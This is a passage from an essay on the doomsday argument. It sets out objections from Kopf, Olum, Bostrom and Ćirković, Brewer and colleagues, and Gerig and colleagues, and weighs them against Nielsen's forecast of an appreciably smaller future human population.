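They also show that the result holds under a weaker assumption than their first one, namely that your position n and the total N are independent except that n can't exceed N. They admit that even this is unrealistic. Someone who knows about nuclear weapons is more likely to have been born around now than near the beginning, and lives in a history that those weapons might cut short.

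Kopf and colleagues found that, for priors P(N) that fall off as $N^{-s}$, an early end depends on the doomsday argument only when s is between 1 and 2. The table shows values calculated from their formulas, with a largest possible total of a million times n.

| s | Expected total if the rank only rules out totals below n | Expected total after the doomsday correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2n | 1.5n |
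| 1.5 | 1,000n | 3n |
| 0.5 | about 330,000n | 1,000n |

Assuming 60 billion past births and 130 million births a year, the expected future in the middle row falls from about 460,000 years to about 920 years.

The reconstruction of Nielsen's figure used s = 1, at the edge of the range where the argument matters. Kopf and colleagues remark that someone who wants such a vague prior should more naturally apply it to P₀(N). In that case the median total, with the same maximum, is 1,000n, and the forecast rises from a few hundred years to 460,000. With a maximum of only 1,000n, the forecast would be about 14,000 years. If Nielsen reasoned this way, his result depended on which of the two probabilities he applied the vague prior to.

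Leslie had already rejected this objection because, in his view, nobody was waiting to be born. He thought it would be sound if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", since a soul that got a body could infer that there were probably many bodies available. Kopf and colleagues reply only that this moves the dispute to the choice between P(N) and P₀(N), which they leave for another time. They say the doomsday argument is unnecessary for anyone who starts from P₀(N), but don't claim to have proved it wrong.

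### Possible people and actual people

Olum considers a case in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would say that the probability of heads was 50% before you saw your room number and is 99% afterwards. Olum says that the probability of tails was 99% before you looked, because far more people would exist in that case, and that seeing the number lowers it to 50%.

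He then replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. If she tosses the coin and picks her subjects at random, being picked is evidence for tails, as Olum says. Leslie's answer is right if she has promised you a place whichever way the coin falls, because being there is then not evidence either way. Olum thinks our existence resembles the random selection. Everyone in the rooms should be able to reason in the same way, but the experimenter can promise places to at most ten people. Treating the promise as a model of birth would mean believing that God was obliged to create you but not most of the people in the thousand rooms.

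This shows that the promise is a poor model, but it doesn't justify using the pool instead, because Leslie denies that there is a pool of people who might be left out. Bostrom's chapter *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* makes a similar point without referring to souls. It argues that only observers who exist regard themselves as samples, and that you could never have found out that you didn't exist.

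Olum has other reasons for treating possible people like actual ones. In one thought experiment, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. We firmly resolve to colonise space if and only if it explodes. An explosion would then lead to a huge future population, making us improbably early among all humans, so by doomsday reasoning our resolution makes the explosion less likely. This would hold even if the star had already exploded and the light hadn't reached us. Olum finds that ridiculous and blames the doomsday argument.

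Olum's separate criticism of Gott probably applies more closely to Nielsen's argument, if Nielsen also used a vague prior. Olum points out that long-lasting things are more likely to be around when we look, and that Gott doesn't correct for this. He tested Gott's method on Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. It worked fairly well for long runs, because the unsuitable prior and the missing correction largely offset each other. For a show only days old, the method gave a 97.5% chance of closing within about 156 days, but the records showed that 78% of such shows did.

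We have no such records for humanity. Olum thinks a sensible prior would have two peaks, one for destroying ourselves fairly soon and one for colonising the galaxy and lasting a very long time. He thinks the number of people who lived before we had the means to destroy ourselves is essentially irrelevant to whether we will.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption also applies where nobody knows their birth rank, and there nothing cancels the extra weight it gives to theories with more observers. In an example of Bostrom's, physicists have two theories that they consider equally probable. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the universe, and the other a trillion times as many. As they prepare an experiment to decide between them, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the second theory is a trillion times more likely. Knowing our rank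 among humans doesn't cancel the extra weight here, because we don't know our rank among all observers in the universe.

Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories had been equally probable. But he suggests the larger the universe a theory describes, the less prior probability it might deserve. We wouldn't give a dollar to a stranger who promised ten dollars tomorrow, or to one who promised ten million, so we must find the promise less credible as it grows.

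In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), Bostrom and Ćirković replied that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, not theories with less matter. They also changed the example so that the two theories agree on the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. Olum's penalty on size then favours neither theory. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the crowded theory and loses. He still gives the other theory only one chance in a million, so he takes the same bet again. Penalising theories for observers instead of size would prevent this, but it would also cancel the self-indication assumption and bring the doomsday argument back.

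That defeats Olum's suggestion about priors. He can still accept the philosopher's conclusion, but then, as Bostrom notes in his chapter, if he gave an infinite number of observers any chance beforehand, he would have to be certain that the universe contains infinitely many.

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argued that doomsday reasoning works even for people who don't know their birth rank, and so could also cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom objects that everyone comes from some planet or region, so coming from ours is no reason to prefer the theory with fewer observers.

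According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the self-indication assumption also seems to conflict with astronomy, because it favours a universe crowded with civilisations and we have detected none. Someone who accepts the assumption therefore needs to explain why observers are scarce. The conflict is mild so far because searches have covered only a small part of the possible signals from the sky.

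Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reject both the philosopher's conclusion and the cancellation. They describe an observer, Alice, by everything she knows about herself, including her birth rank. Only one place in human history has that rank, so a larger total doesn't give her more chances to exist. They treat her as selected from all N humans, which contributes a factor of 1/N, and the doomsday shift remains. If the description left out her rank, her chances of existing would rise with N, but learning the rank would cancel that rise.

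Without the selection step, Brewer and colleagues' calculation gives Kopf and colleagues' answer for the human race and the philosopher's answer for the universe. Alice, starting from a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, would then be 99.9% sure from her existence alone that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites. With the selection step, she can rule out only that observers are so rare that there would probably be none. To justify this step, Brewer and colleagues imagine a programmer who writes a program to analyse its user's memories and can't predict which of the N observers will use it. This is close to simply adopting the self-sampling assumption, and a reader who sides with Olum has little reason to grant it.

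### If there are many civilisations

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, set aside the self-indication assumption because they disagree about it among themselves. They count only observers who actually exist, but suppose that the universe contains many civilisations. The "long-lived" ones have R times as many members in total as the "short-lived" ones.

We are R times more likely to find ourselves in any given long-lived civilisation than in any given short-lived one but, given that we are in it, R times less likely to be among its early members. The two effects cancel, so our chance of a long future is f, the share of civilisations that are long-lived. Leslie's objection about souls doesn't apply here, because all these observers exist.

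However, we don't know f, and our early position is evidence that it is low:

$$P(\text{early} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + f(R-1)}.$$

McCutcheon's reconstruction of Carter uses the same formula, with R equal to 1,000 and x in place of 1 − f. If every value of f was equally likely beforehand, our chance of a long future becomes

$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{early}) = \frac{1}{\ln R} - \frac{1}{R-1},$$

or about 7% when R is a million. The traditional argument, starting from a 50% chance, would leave one in a million.

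Our chance of survival falls as the number of dangers rises. If R is a billion and the share surviving each danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, our chance is about 5% with one danger, 0.5% with two and less than 0.1% with three. Our chance also depends heavily on what we believe about dangers we haven't thought of. Suppose half of all civilisations survive each danger, and we expect about three dangers on average. If the probability of larger numbers of dangers falls off like the tail of a bell curve, our chance is about 2%. If it falls off only exponentially, our chance is about four in a million. So the milder result holds for only some reasonable priors.

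Human births alone no longer settle Nielsen's forecast. If we knew how other civilisations had fared, we would use their record instead of our birth rank. Because we don't, we have a reason for pessimism about civilisations in general, but no date. Nielsen's alternative of a much smaller population is still a pessimistic outcome, since a humanity that dwindled to a few million people could last for a very long time and still be "short-lived" by this count.

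### The reference class and the smaller population

It is also unclear who belongs in the reference class. Olum changes the coin toss so that heads produces ten humans, and tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. The probability of heads is 99% if chimpanzees are in your reference class and 50% if they aren't. It therefore depends on the mental abilities of chimpanzees, even though you know you aren't one. With the self-indication assumption, the probability is 50% in either case.

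Brewer and colleagues think the choice of class makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question. If Alice counts the whole genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens*, she gets a similar argument about a larger group, with a higher rank for herself and a more optimistic forecast. But adding observers can also change the answer about humans. Suppose we knew of 100 quadrillion other observers who would exist whatever happened to us. Your chance of being one particular human would then be almost the same with 200 billion humans as with 200 trillion, and the thousandfold shift would shrink to 0.2%.

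Bostrom and Ćirković reject the doomsday argument for a related reason, without using the self-indication assumption. They allow a person's reference class to change from moment to moment, depending partly on what the person knows. Someone whose class included only people born before 2100, for example, would learn nothing from their birth rank about the number of births after that date. Both Nielsen's and Leslie's versions of the argument therefore require a reason to include distant future people in the class.

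None of these objections depends on whether humanity dies out or shrinks. Nielsen's prediction allows for both, so it is more likely to come true than a prediction of extinction. It would be contradicted if, several centuries from now, the population were as large as it is today.

Nielsen's sentence is harder to refute than it should be because the word "appreciably" is vague. A fall of a fifth would arguably satisfy it, although the argument requires a much larger one.

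The population may also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with birth ranks. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects human extinction by 2394 by extending the recent fall in the number of young children per adult of childbearing age. Extending a five-year trend over 369 years is a poor way to forecast, but a long decline in fertility is plausible, and it would fulfil Nielsen's prediction without supporting his reasoning. A failed prediction would be weak evidence against the argument too, since the reconstructed formula gives only about even odds of an end within five centuries.
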